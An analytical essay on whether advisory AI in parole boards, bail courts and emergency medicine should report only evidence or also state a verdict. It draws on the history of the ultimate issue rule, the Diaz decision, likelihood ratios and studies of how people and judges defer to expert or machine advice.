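# Should advisory AI state the verdict? Limiting decision support in courts, clinics and parole hearings to evidence

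## What an advisory system can say, from evidence to verdict

An advisory system is software that informs a decision which a named person or panel must make and answer for. American bail judges see scores from such systems, some parole boards read risk ratings, and researchers have tested displays that suggest treatments to emergency doctors. Some people who design or study these systems argue that the software should set out the evidence and stop before the conclusion. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls tools that do this "pre-conclusive" and contrasts them with the more common "recommend and defend" approach, in which software gives an answer and then explains it. Others reply that an accurate answer is the most useful thing the software can offer. Both sides need to know where evidence ends and the conclusion begins, and a single case shows why people disagree about that.

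A parole panel must decide whether Daniel Marsh, an invented prisoner, is suitable for release. He is 41 and has served ten years of a sixteen-year sentence for armed robbery. His suitability is what lawyers call the ultimate issue, the question the decision-maker has to answer. The table shows what a system could put on the panel's screen, starting with the least conclusive output.

| Level | What the panel sees about Marsh |
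|---|---|
| 1. Source documents | The sentencing remarks, his conduct record, a psychologist's report and a letter from his sister, with a search box |
| 2. Organised evidence | For release: three years without a disciplinary charge, a drug programme, a home with his sister. Against: a failed drug test four years ago, an earlier breach of parole |
| 3. Answer to an intermediate question | "The file is consistent with a personality disorder" |
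| 4. Risk score | "Chance of a new violent conviction within two years: 18%" |
| 5. Label | "Moderate risk" |
| 6. Recommendation | "Do not release" |
| 7. Default | "Refusal takes effect on 14 March unless the panel enters written reasons for release" |

Even the first two levels involve choices that can push a panel towards a conclusion the output never states. A search tool ranks some pages above others, and a two-column summary leaves out most of the file. Correctional Service Canada ran a small trial of AI at about this level in 2026, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Canada testing AI to profile federal inmates, raising bias and rights concerns*. The tool was meant to help staff organise and review documents when they draft profiles of new prisoners. The agency used anonymised or synthetic data and had not put the tool into operation. Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties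 Association warned that AI could replicate outdated or incorrect records, which could affect parole.

An intermediate question is one that the panel answers on the way to the ultimate issue. For example, whether Marsh has a personality disorder matters to release but does not settle it. Other intermediate questions come much closer to settling it. If the system answered "Will Marsh rob someone within a year?", the panel would have little left to decide, even though the system never mentioned release.

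A risk label is a risk score with a cut-off applied. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for American bail hearings, produces scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court and for a new arrest before trial, according to the page for its *PSA Scoring App*. It may also add a label, a flag for an elevated likelihood of a violent arrest. In Marsh's case, once the panel has seen the 18% figure, all it learns from "moderate risk" is where somebody drew the line between low and moderate. The wording of Michigan's parole guidelines goes further and names the outcome itself, sorting prisoners by "probability of parole". An older account by CAPPS, the Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending, put the cut-off for "high probability" at no more than a 5% risk of an assaultive offence. Whether 5% is the right figure depends on how much danger the public should accept, which cannot be determined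 from data about the prisoner.

A recommendation and a default can carry the same message, but a default takes more effort to reject. Michigan's *Corrections Code of 1953*, in its current form, allows the parole board to depart from the guidelines only for "substantial and compelling objective reasons stated in writing". For prisoners whose offences date from December 2018 or later, it also lists the eleven circumstances that can justify refusing someone with a high probability of parole. Screen design can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated test environment for psychologists working with AI, confirming the system's prediction takes one click, while overriding it brings up an extra attestation step.

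*Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) reproduces an older ten-step engineering scale, the Sheridan-Verplanck levels of automation. The scale separates software that suggests an option from software that acts unless a human vetoes it. It does not separate a bundle of documents from a risk score, because neither picks an action. Much of the argument about software for parole panels concerns tools at that lower end of the scale.

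### How a score becomes a verdict

A rule can make the 18% figure grounds for refusing parole, although the figure alone does not require refusal. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a tool called TIGER to help prison officials identify the classes or counselling a prisoner needed. From 2018 the scores also fed into parole decisions, and LSU (2021) described them as a guide to who should or should not leave prison on parole. In 2024 the state legislature made a low-risk rating a condition of getting a parole hearing. ProPublica reported that at least 70 hearings were cancelled between 1 August and 13 December that year because of prisoners' scores.

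Two of the prisoners in that report, Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander, had the same moderate rating and similar criminal histories. In 2021, a board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong, his warden praised his work, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. In 2024, Alexander received a letter cancelling his hearing. The law had changed to give the rating more force than a default, since the board could no longer override it.

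Decision-makers can habitually treat a score as a verdict even when no rule requires it. Before the new law took effect, some members of the Louisiana board refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the same board, treated the score as advice and told ProPublica that he gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed programmes.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar pattern in consumer credit in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the score to lenders. The bank made the formal decision, but a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, in the court's words as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that the score itself counts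 as an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. A ban on recommendations would not have covered SCHUFA's scores, nor would it have helped Alexander, because TIGER supplied only a rating and the statute set the consequence.

Designers can also use a rule to stop a tool from addressing the ultimate issue, which for a bail judge is whether to detain the defendant before trial or release them, and on what conditions. Many American courts pair risk scores with a release conditions matrix, a table that matches scores to suggested conditions such as court reminders or monitoring. The organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) advises in *Promoting Success* that the matrix should never include detention. California Courts (2024) similarly explains that another pretrial tool's matrix becomes relevant only once someone has decided to release the person. These systems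 recommend conditions and make no recommendation on detention, but a judge can still infer one from a score of 6 out of 6.

For an emergency doctor, the ultimate issue is what to do for the patient now. Doctors treating severely injured children must decide, with little time and incomplete information, whether a child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed one display for these doctors that synthesised the patient's information and another that added a recommendation. Evidence is harder to separate from verdict here than at a parole hearing, because "severe blood loss" formally answers an intermediate question but nearly settles the decision to transfuse.

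### Four limits that people confuse

People who agree that software "should not decide" may have quite different restrictions in mind.

The strictest rule is that the system never states the conclusion. Marsh's panel would get only the documents, the two columns and perhaps an answer on personality disorder. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes this kind of system, called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one.

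A limit on timing is much weaker. The system reaches a conclusion but reveals it only after the human has committed to an answer. In one condition of the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their minds. Under this limit, Marsh's panel would have to write down "release" or "refuse" before the recommendation appeared. The panel would then have a position to test the advice against, but it would still see the verdict. People may also become attached to their first answer and resist good advice that contradicts it, a possibility that *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* raises but does not measure.

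Some designs state the conclusion only on request. *To Trust or to Think* also included a condition that hid the suggestion by default. With such a design, Marsh's panel could go through the whole hearing without the recommendation or call it up in the first minute, so how much the limit restrains the panel depends on its members.

Under mandatory human review, the system can still state its conclusion, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a model that makes a preliminary determination about whether a patient is eligible for emergency care, which a nurse then approves or overrides. This guards against the model turning a patient away without anyone checking, but the nurse may still start with the model's answer in mind. When a hospital or court promises that "a human always decides", it commits to review but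 not to any limit on what that person sees first.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and anchoring

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on machines. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category supposedly suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, with errors planted in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed machine advice, not how often products on the market mislead them.

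Under-reliance means rejecting advice when it is right. In one condition of an experiment reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged pairs of faces and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. When the AI correctly contradicted them, participants kept their wrong answer about 41% of the time.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that counting how often people agree with a system cannot reveal either error. A researcher also needs to know the correct answer and, for the more exact measures, what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, but a parole board mostly cannot, because if it refuses Marsh parole, nobody finds out what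 he would have done outside.

Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen number or answer on a later judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. A standard measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

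An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the expert adopted it completely. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They note that moving halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational. But inaccurate advice also influenced the experts, and it led them to give up a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%.

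### What each side fears

Supporters of a limit fear that when an AI states a verdict, the human will sign off on it instead of judging the case. Koon expects three things to contribute to this: a more complicated world, steadily improving AI, and models whose reasoning people cannot follow. This may not lower accuracy. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations were about as accurate overall as people who received support for testing hypotheses, but they required less evidence before deciding. A prisoner could reasonably object to a parole panel requiring less evidence, even if its error rate stayed the same. Keith Jones, a former member of the Louisiana parole board, applied the same concern to the board itself when he asked "Why have a parole board?" in discussing the 2024 law with ProPublica.

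Opponents of limiting AI to evidence fear avoidable mistakes. If the system is right and the human never hears its answer, someone stays in prison or goes without a transfusion for no good reason. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance has had too little study and can do as much harm as over-reliance. In the team question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help and let it mislead them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Quizzes are very different from parole hearings, but the ACLU of Michigan made a similar complaint about the state's parole board under the law before 2018. It argued that prisoners whom the guidelines scored as low risk stayed inside because the board could cite impressions such as "lacks empathy" without evidence. The ACLU was arguing for one side, but it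 was right that people also make errors when they judge unaided, and limiting the software leaves those errors uncorrected.

Clinicians are similarly divided. Mastrianni and colleagues found that some emergency providers liked having a recommendation to check their decisions against, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when someone disregards the advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the worse error, using the example of ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the software has at worst added nothing, whereas she may give the wrong dose if she accepts a wrong answer. The argument is sound where the fallback is good. It is much weaker in a trauma room, where a child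 who needs blood and does not get it may die, and it is doubtful at a parole hearing, where the fallback is the unaided panel. Marsh will spend more years in prison if his panel ignores a sound low estimate of his risk, and someone else may be harmed if it ignores a sound warning.

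## Why courts once barred experts from stating the conclusion

Courts had to decide how far an adviser may go long before advisory software existed, because expert witnesses raise the same problem. The expert knows things the jury does not, but the jury decides the case. By the late nineteenth century, several American states had adopted the ultimate issue rule, which let a witness help the jury reach its answer but not state that answer.

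The rule led to fine distinctions. Justice Clarence Thomas collected several of them in the US Supreme Court case *Diaz v. United States* (2024). In an Iowa case of 1899, a witness could describe a dead woman's state of mind when she signed her will but could not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one. In a Michigan case of 1933, a witness could testify that malpractice might have caused a patient's condition, but only the jury could say whether it was the sole cause.

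Thomas noted that the exact origins of the rule are unclear. Part of the worry behind it came from a change in the expert's audience from judge to jury, which *The Admissibility of Expert Witness Testimony* (Olicker, 1988) describes. In 1353, surgeons who had not seen a fight helped an English judge decide whether the wound amounted to mayhem. By the late 1700s, experts were addressing the jury instead. In 1782, Lord Mansfield allowed an engineer named Smeaton to give his opinion on why a harbour had filled up, because the cause was "a matter of science".

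The American judge Learned Hand disliked this arrangement, as Buchanan (2006) explains in *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue*, because he thought that an expert whom the jury believed would in effect take the jury's place. If two experts disagreed, the jury had no means of choosing between them, because a jury able to choose would not have needed experts. Hand wanted a neutral tribunal of experts to hear the expert evidence and give the jury a single conclusion, which it could accept or reject.

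John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law, attacked the ultimate issue rule in his 1904 treatise. He rejected the claims that an opinion on the ultimate issue usurps the jury's function and that a witness must avoid the very issue before the jury, calling both "erroneous theories". A witness cannot usurp that function, he argued, because the jury can reject the opinion. He also thought the rule excluded testimony on the questions where jurors most needed help. His test was whether the evidence gave the jury useful information that it could not get otherwise. By the middle of the twentieth century commentators had come to agree with him, but many courts still applied the rule.

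Legislators then removed most of the rule. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Civil Evidence Act 1972 lets qualified experts give opinions on any relevant matter in civil cases, including "an issue in the proceedings in question". Parliament made no such change for criminal trials, where the rule still exists in principle but lawyers often ignore it in practice, according to Oxford University Press' *Criminal and civil cases*. One reason, according to the textbook chapter *Evidence of Opinion*, is that the expert's view may already be obvious from the rest of the testimony, so stopping the expert from stating it would be artificial.

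Federal Rule of Evidence 704, which took effect in the United States in 1975, provided that an opinion is not objectionable just because it "embraces an ultimate issue". But the drafters did not think experts should always give such an opinion. Olicker points to their note on a neighbouring rule, in which they encouraged experts to explain the relevant principles and leave the jury to apply them where it can. Supporters of evidence-only software now propose something similar, but the drafters left the choice to the lawyers in each case.

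### Rule 704(b) and the drug courier

In 1981 John Hinckley shot and wounded President Reagan. At his trial both sides called experts, who gave opposite opinions on whether he was insane, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress responded in 1984 with Rule 704(b), which bars experts in criminal cases from stating an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that forms part of the crime or of a defence. Under the rule, those matters are "for the trier of fact alone", meaning the jury, or the judge where there is no jury.

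Buchanan finds two concerns in the congressional reports. The House committee wrote that nobody can claim expertise in "the legal and moral decision involved". The Senate committee wanted to end the "spectacle" of experts contradicting each other about the verdict. Psychiatrists could still describe a defendant's illness and its features.

Lawyers soon tried to introduce the forbidden opinion indirectly, and courts ruled inconsistently on these attempts. One court held that a witness should not have said that the defendant "was well aware", because the phrase came too close to the legal requirement of knowledge. Another excluded a psychologist's opinion about a hypothetical person with the defendant's exact clinical history. But a third court accepted evidence about a hypothetical person who had the defendant's mental condition and had drunk the same amount of beer, as long as the expert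 discussed only the capacity to form an intention.

*Diaz* raised the same problem with a statistic instead of a hypothetical person. In August 2020 border officers found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in a car that Delilah Diaz was driving from Mexico into the United States. She said she had not known about the drugs, and the prosecution had to prove that she had. The government's expert was Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had not worked on her case. As the US Supreme Court recounted, the trial judge let Flood testify that most couriers know what they are carrying, but not that all do. The jury convicted her.

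The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Thomas reasoned for the majority that a statement about all couriers would have been an opinion about Diaz because it includes her, whereas a statement about most couriers leaves the jury to decide whether she is an exception. On this reading, Rule 704(b) forbids only a conclusion about the defendant's own mental state.

Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in dissent that an expert plainly could not say that Diaz herself "most likely knew". He saw no real difference between saying that and saying that most people like her know. He also asked what would happen if an expert testified that 99% of couriers know. The majority gave no figure at which such testimony becomes an opinion about the defendant.

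Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority and pointed out that defendants benefit too. Diaz had called a car specialist to testify that a driver of her car would almost certainly not have known about the drugs. Under the majority's reading, a psychiatrist can also tell jurors that people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's generally do not appreciate that violence is wrong when they commit it. Bloomberg Tax's *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides* (2024) argued that the decision effectively nullified the rule.

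That goes slightly too far, since an expert still cannot say "she knew". But *Diaz* shows that a ban achieves little if it covers only conclusions about the individual. Like Flood's testimony, the 18% risk score for Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, describes a group. It is the share of people with similar records who are later convicted of a violent offence. If a parole authority copied Rule 704(b) into its software policy, the system could not display "Marsh will reoffend", but it could still display the score.

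### What survives

Courts still exclude some conclusions, but now under several different rules. The Massachusetts Court System's *Guide to Evidence Section 704. Opinion on ultimate issue* (2026) gives the modern position that an opinion is not objectionable just because it touches the ultimate issue. Under the guide, witnesses still may not give opinions on guilt, on whether another witness is telling the truth, or on questions of law. For instance, a medical examiner could not testify that a death was "homicide", but a paediatrician could testify that a baby's injuries were not accidental. A detective may say that a quantity of drugs was consistent with an intent to distribute. The line between law and fact is sometimes blurred, according to the guide.

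Canadian judges have kept more of the old caution. Singleton Urquhart Reynolds Vogel's *The Ultimate Issue Rule* (2025) describes how the Supreme Court of Canada relaxed the ban for ordinary witnesses in 1982 and for experts in 1994. A judge now first checks that the expert's evidence is relevant and necessary, that the expert is properly qualified, and that no other rule excludes the evidence. The judge then weighs its benefits against its risks, including prejudice to one side. The closer the opinion comes to the ultimate issue, the more strictly the judge applies the necessity requirement.

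In a 2024 negligence case, a British Columbia judge struck out a paragraph of an expert's report that was "framed exactly as a final judgment", but admitted the unobjectionable paragraphs. The judge conceded that the struck paragraph would have been helpful, and Wigmore would have admitted it for that reason. The Canadian approach lets judges remove parts of a report and keep the rest, which is easier to copy in software than a blanket ban. For example, a hospital could remove the recommendation from a display and leave the findings.

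English criminal courts rely more on what the judge tells the jury. Crown Prosecution Service guidance states that an expert's opinion does not bind the magistrates or jury. Harwood's *Drawing the line* discusses *R v Sellu* (2016), in which experts had said outright whether a surgeon's conduct was grossly negligent. The Court of Appeal overturned the surgeon's manslaughter conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what gross negligence meant. The experts' opinions made a careful explanation more important, because without one the jury had little else to go on.

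CLIC's *The ultimate issue*, a guide for the public in Hong Kong, shows how little can separate the evidence from the conclusion. An expert may say that fingerprints from a packet of cocaine match the defendant's but should not conclude that the defendant touched the packet. CLIC admits that this restriction is artificial and says that, in practice, judges warn jurors they need not accept the expert's view.

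### Six reasons for a bar, and the replies

The oldest reason is that the decision belongs to someone other than the expert. In 1873 an Illinois court worried that an expert's answer would leave the jury with "no other duty but that of recording the finding". Wigmore's reply is right about authority. If a screen shows "Do not release", Marsh's panel has as much power to release him as it had before. It took a statute to remove that power from Louisiana's parole board in 2024.

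A panel may have the power to disagree but seldom use it, so fear of excessive deference is a stronger reason for the bar than fear of usurpation. Canadian judges have warned that jurors may give too much weight to "a witness of impressive antecedents", and Jackson accepted in *Diaz* that over-reliance on experts is a serious risk in criminal trials. She answered that courts have other safeguards, including cross-examination, jury instructions and the power to exclude unreliable testimony. Psychologists have used mock juries to study whether jurors defer too much. Hand's dilemma, however, counts against barring experts' conclusions, because someone who cannot tell whether a psychologist's conclusion is sound may be no better at judging the test results behind it.

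Congress gave more weight to the argument that the conclusion contains a legal or moral judgment outside the expert's field. The House committee's example was civil commitment, where a court detains someone because of mental illness. Deciding whether a person is dangerous enough to detain means weighing public safety against that person's liberty, and psychiatrists have no special skill at that. The argument holds for questions of this kind, but some ultimate issues are purely factual, such as who fired the gun in a murder case. A bar based on this argument should therefore cover conclusions like "unsuitable for release" but not factual ones.

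Philosophers make a more general version of the argument. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that reasoning about what to do always needs a premise about what matters, and that a prediction cannot supply one. Holm's example is a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity that is very important to her. A perfect forecast of the treatment's effects would still not settle whether she should have it. In Marsh's case the reasoning might run:

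1. Marsh has an 18% chance of a new violent conviction within two years.
2. The panel should refuse release when that chance is above 10%.
3. Therefore the panel should refuse to release Marsh.

Line 3 does not follow from line 1 without line 2, which is a value judgment like Michigan's 5% cut-off. Any system that recommends refusal must therefore contain a similar judgment, even if its designers never wrote it down.

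This does not prove that the system should withhold its recommendation. If the parole board chose the 10% threshold, the software only compares two numbers. The panel can be misled when a designer chose the threshold and the screen does not show it. Showing the threshold next to the recommendation would solve much of that problem. Hannah's case is harder, because nobody can set a threshold for her before learning what she values.

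An adviser may also not have seen all the evidence. In another British Columbia case of 2024, the judge complained that an expert had answered questions "that the court must deal with after hearing all of the evidence". A psychologist who writes about Marsh in March cannot know what he will tell the panel in June. One remedy is to make the opinion conditional. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Legal obligations* (2024) requires expert witnesses in English and Welsh criminal cases to state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion and to make clear when it is provisional. A system could do the same by listing the documents it used. It might have processed more of the file than any panel member has read, in which case this reason for barring a conclusion applies only to what emerges at the hearing.

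Another concern is responsibility. If Marsh's panel refuses him and the refusal turns out to be unjustified, somebody should have to explain it, and "the system recommended it" is a poor explanation. Holm makes a similar point about doctors, who must be able to justify the evidence they rely on when they discuss treatment with a patient. But limiting the system's output does not guarantee that the panel will explain its decision. English civil judges have heard experts' opinions on the issues themselves since 1972 and still have to give reasons for their own decisions. A recorded recommendation can help, because a reviewer can ask the panel why it agreed. If the system's choice of evidence only implies an answer, the reviewer may never learn that it influenced the panel.

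Finally, grounds are easier to cross-examine than a bare conclusion. Flood conceded under cross-examination that drug organisations sometimes use couriers who do not know what they are carrying, and Diaz's lawyer could use that concession. He could have done little with an expert who only repeated that she was guilty. *Legal obligations* quotes the traditional duty of experts to give the court the criteria "for testing the accuracy of their conclusions". That duty presupposes that the expert states a conclusion. The need to test it is a reason to require grounds, but a court can require them without banning the conclusion. Buchanan reports that courts have held that an expert who makes the reasons clear can reduce the harm done by an opinion on the ultimate issue.

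Software complicates this last reason. Some AI models are so complex that nobody can follow how they reach an output, so engineers add a second program to produce an explanation afterwards. Holm discusses critics who object that these explanations may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. If they are right, a panel that questioned the stated grounds would not be testing what produced the advice. Holm answers that simplified models in science can still explain things, but accepts that explanations of AI do not yet meet the same standard.

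Of the six arguments, the one from value judgments is the strongest for barring even an accurate adviser from stating a conclusion, but it applies only where the conclusion contains a value judgment. The argument from deference depends on how people behave. The other four mostly support less drastic measures, such as requiring advisers to state their assumptions and grounds, and requiring decision-makers to write reasons.

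### Reporting the strength of the evidence

As a compromise that avoids several of these objections, forensic scientists can report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The ratio gives the jury a measure of how strongly the evidence supports one hypothesis over the other, without giving them a probability that the suspect is guilty.

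Suppose a burglar left blood on a broken window, and a partial DNA profile from it matches the suspect. The match was certain to occur if the blood is his, and one unrelated person in 1,000 would match by chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000. To get from there to a probability, the jury needs the odds that the blood was his before anyone considered the DNA:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

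If the blood could equally have come from the suspect or any of 10,000 other people, the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, which is one chance in eleven, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about ten of the other 10,000 would also match, so the suspect is one of roughly eleven candidates.

Now suppose other evidence had already made it as likely as not that the blood was his. The starting odds are even, and the same DNA result raises them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. The laboratory's work is identical in both cases. Anyone who hears "one in 1,000" and concludes that there is a one in 1,000 chance the blood is someone else's has left out the starting odds.

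The scientist can do this work without seeing the rest of the evidence, and the defence can challenge the figure of one in 1,000. The jury supplies the starting odds. Flood did roughly the reverse in *Diaz*, because he gave the jury starting odds and said nothing about what set Diaz apart from other couriers. If an expert testified that 99% of couriers know, the starting odds would be 99 to 1, and Diaz would need evidence 99 times more probable if she were ignorant than if she knew just to make the odds even.

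Marsh's 18% combines a base rate with the evidence from his record. Suppose that 10% of released prisoners are convicted of new violence within two years, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a record like his is twice as common among them as among the rest. His odds are then 2 to 9, or a risk of about 18%. A system could show the panel the 10% base rate and the doubling of the odds separately. The panel could then ask whether the 10% came from prisoners like those it sees. If the true base rate were 4%, the same record would imply a risk of about 8%.

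The method has limits. Many people will skip the multiplication or get it wrong. The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis, so the figure of 1,000 would fall sharply if the other possible source were the suspect's brother, who shares much of his DNA. A panel can multiply the ratios for separate items only if the items are independent. Marsh's failed drug test and his breach of parole might reflect the same addiction, in which case multiplying would count it twice.

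A likelihood ratio also needs a hypothesis that is true or false. An emergency doctor could use one for "this child is bleeding internally", but there is none for "this child should have a transfusion", because that depends partly on how the doctor weighs the harm of an unnecessary transfusion against the harm of a missed one.

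## Studies of jurors and judges who hear an expert's conclusion

One argument for keeping an expert's conclusion from a jury is that jurors who hear it will adopt it instead of weighing the evidence. Psychologists can test this prediction by giving mock jurors the same insanity case with and without the opinion that Rule 704(b) forbids.

Such an experiment has to vary how close the expert comes to stating the verdict. Before the bar became law, US senators discussed a hypothetical case in which a mother on trial for killing her son says she thought she was killing Satan. A psychiatrist could give only a diagnosis, such as a psychotic illness, offer the intermediate opinion that she truly mistook her victim's identity, or call her insane. Slovenko (2006), in *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony*, recounts that Dr Seymour Halleck told the senators an expert's job was to report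 the mistake. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that finding would not already settle what she had intended.

### Mock jurors and the insanity defence

Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, gave each participant one of ten versions of an insanity case. Experts testified for the defence, the prosecution, both or neither. They gave either a diagnosis only, an opinion one step short of the ultimate issue, or an opinion on whether the defendant was sane. The level of testimony did not affect the pattern of verdicts.

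Jurors may defer to the expert's conclusion even if their verdicts are the same without it. Fulero and Finkel found signs that jurors infer a conclusion the expert never gave, or wrongly remember hearing one. If a juror hears only "schizophrenia" and later recalls that the psychiatrist called the defendant insane, barring the conclusion has not kept it from that juror. The experiment would then have compared jurors who heard the conclusion with jurors who supplied it themselves.

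Both readings count against a ban, because it is unnecessary if jurors do not defer to the expert and ineffective if they fill in the missing conclusion themselves. The second possibility is also a problem for evidence-only software. A member of the panel considering Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, might see his failed drug test and breach of parole on the screen and later remember that "the system was against release", a recommendation nobody could check because the system never made it.

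The lack of an effect should also be interpreted cautiously, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. If 50 mock jurors heard each of two versions and about half chose insanity overall, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between the groups. An experiment of that size could easily miss the effect of an opinion that shifted one verdict in ten, which would matter a great deal to a lawyer.

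Fulero and Finkel could predict verdicts much better from the ideas that jurors applied to the case, which accounted for between 50% and 67% of the variation in verdicts. The level of testimony did not significantly change that share. This fits the view that jurors decide by their own understanding of insanity, although a juror who has already settled on a verdict may also describe the case in terms that suit it.

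Some critics had expected the ban to achieve little. Rogers and Ewing (1989), in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions*, called it a "cosmetic fix" that would obscure the more substantive problems with insanity evaluations. Rudolph Giuliani, then a federal prosecutor, had warned that psychiatric testimony without a conclusion would be "all gobbledygook". Slovenko agrees with the critics and argues that the rule deprives jurors of a clear summary of the psychiatrist's view.

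The American Psychiatric Association supported the ban for a different reason, which an experiment that counts verdicts cannot test. It told Congress that in many insanity trials the psychiatrists on both sides agree about the nature and even the extent of the defendant's disorder, and contradict each other only when the law makes them answer yes or no to a legal question. Leaving out the conclusion could therefore show a jury how much the experts agree, even if it changed no verdicts.

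### How often judges follow the evaluator

Court records allow a different test, because they show what an expert concluded and what a judge then decided. The best-studied question is competence to stand trial. A defendant is competent if he has a factual and rational understanding of the charges and can assist his lawyer. Roesch, Zapf and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and Assessing Competency to Stand Trial*, cite estimates of 25,000 to 39,000 competence evaluations a year in the United States, and say competence comes up far more often than the insanity defence.

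In 2004 Patricia Zapf and colleagues asked in an article title whether courts had abdicated this decision to clinicians. Research indicated that courts agreed with clinicians' recommendations more than 90% of the time, and several state studies have found similar rates. *Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* (2018) reports results for an Indiana court that handles defendants with serious mental illness, along with earlier figures from Ohio and Hawaii.

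| Court | What the evaluators concluded | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio mental health court | One evaluator per case, 80 reports | Same as the evaluator in every case |
| Hawaii | All agreed: competent | Competent in 97% |
| Hawaii | All agreed: incompetent | Incompetent in 100% |
| Hawaii | Two against one | Same as the majority in 78.3% |
| Indiana mental health court | Both: competent | Competent in 26 of 26 |
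| Indiana mental health court | Both: incompetent | Incompetent in 40 of 45 |
| Indiana mental health court | One each way | Competent in 52%, incompetent in 48% |

A judge could agree with the evaluator this often without deferring to the evaluator's conclusion, or even reading it. Suppose that in 80 of every 100 cases the defendant's condition is so plain that anyone would reach the same answer, and that in the other 20 the judge and the evaluator each toss a coin. They will agree in all 80 plain cases and in about half of the other 20, or about 90% of the time.

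Many of the real cases were probably clear-cut. In the Ohio court, 88% of the defendants found incompetent had a psychotic disorder, compared with 39% of those found competent. In Hawaii, evaluators agreed about competence more often when they agreed that the defendant was psychotic. A judge who saw such a defendant in the courtroom might have reached the same answer unaided.

Sharing information also raises agreement. When pairs of psychologists in Michigan interviewed defendants together, they agreed in all 44 evaluations. In Utah, a review of 50 pairs of evaluations found agreement in 82%. The Michigan psychologists may have agreed because one followed the other, or just because both heard the same answers. Similarly, a judge who agrees with an evaluator may be following the evaluator's conclusion or responding to the same evidence, since the report contains both the conclusion and much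 of the evidence for it.

Cases where the evaluators disagree are more revealing, because the judge cannot follow all of them. The Indiana judge found about half of the defendants in such cases competent. In Hawaii, judges sided with the majority of evaluators in more than three-quarters of split cases, but the evidence may well have favoured the majority too.

Judges in different courts also depart from the experts in different directions. In Hawaii they usually did so to find a defendant incompetent, apparently because they were reluctant to try anyone whose competence was in doubt. The Indiana judge overruled two evaluators who agreed with each other five times, each time to find the defendant competent. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the judge did not always follow even a unanimous expert opinion.

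### Sanity and release

*Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013), in which Neil Gowensmith, Marcus Boccaccini and Daniel Murrie summarise their work in Hawaii for The Jury Expert, suggests that judges who defer to experts on competence do not do so on other questions, as they would if they deferred out of habit. Hawaii's courts appoint three independent evaluators in felony cases, and neither side hires them. The researchers compared competence with two harder questions: whether a defendant was sane at the time of the crime, and whether someone previously acquitted as insane was ready to leave hospital under conditions.

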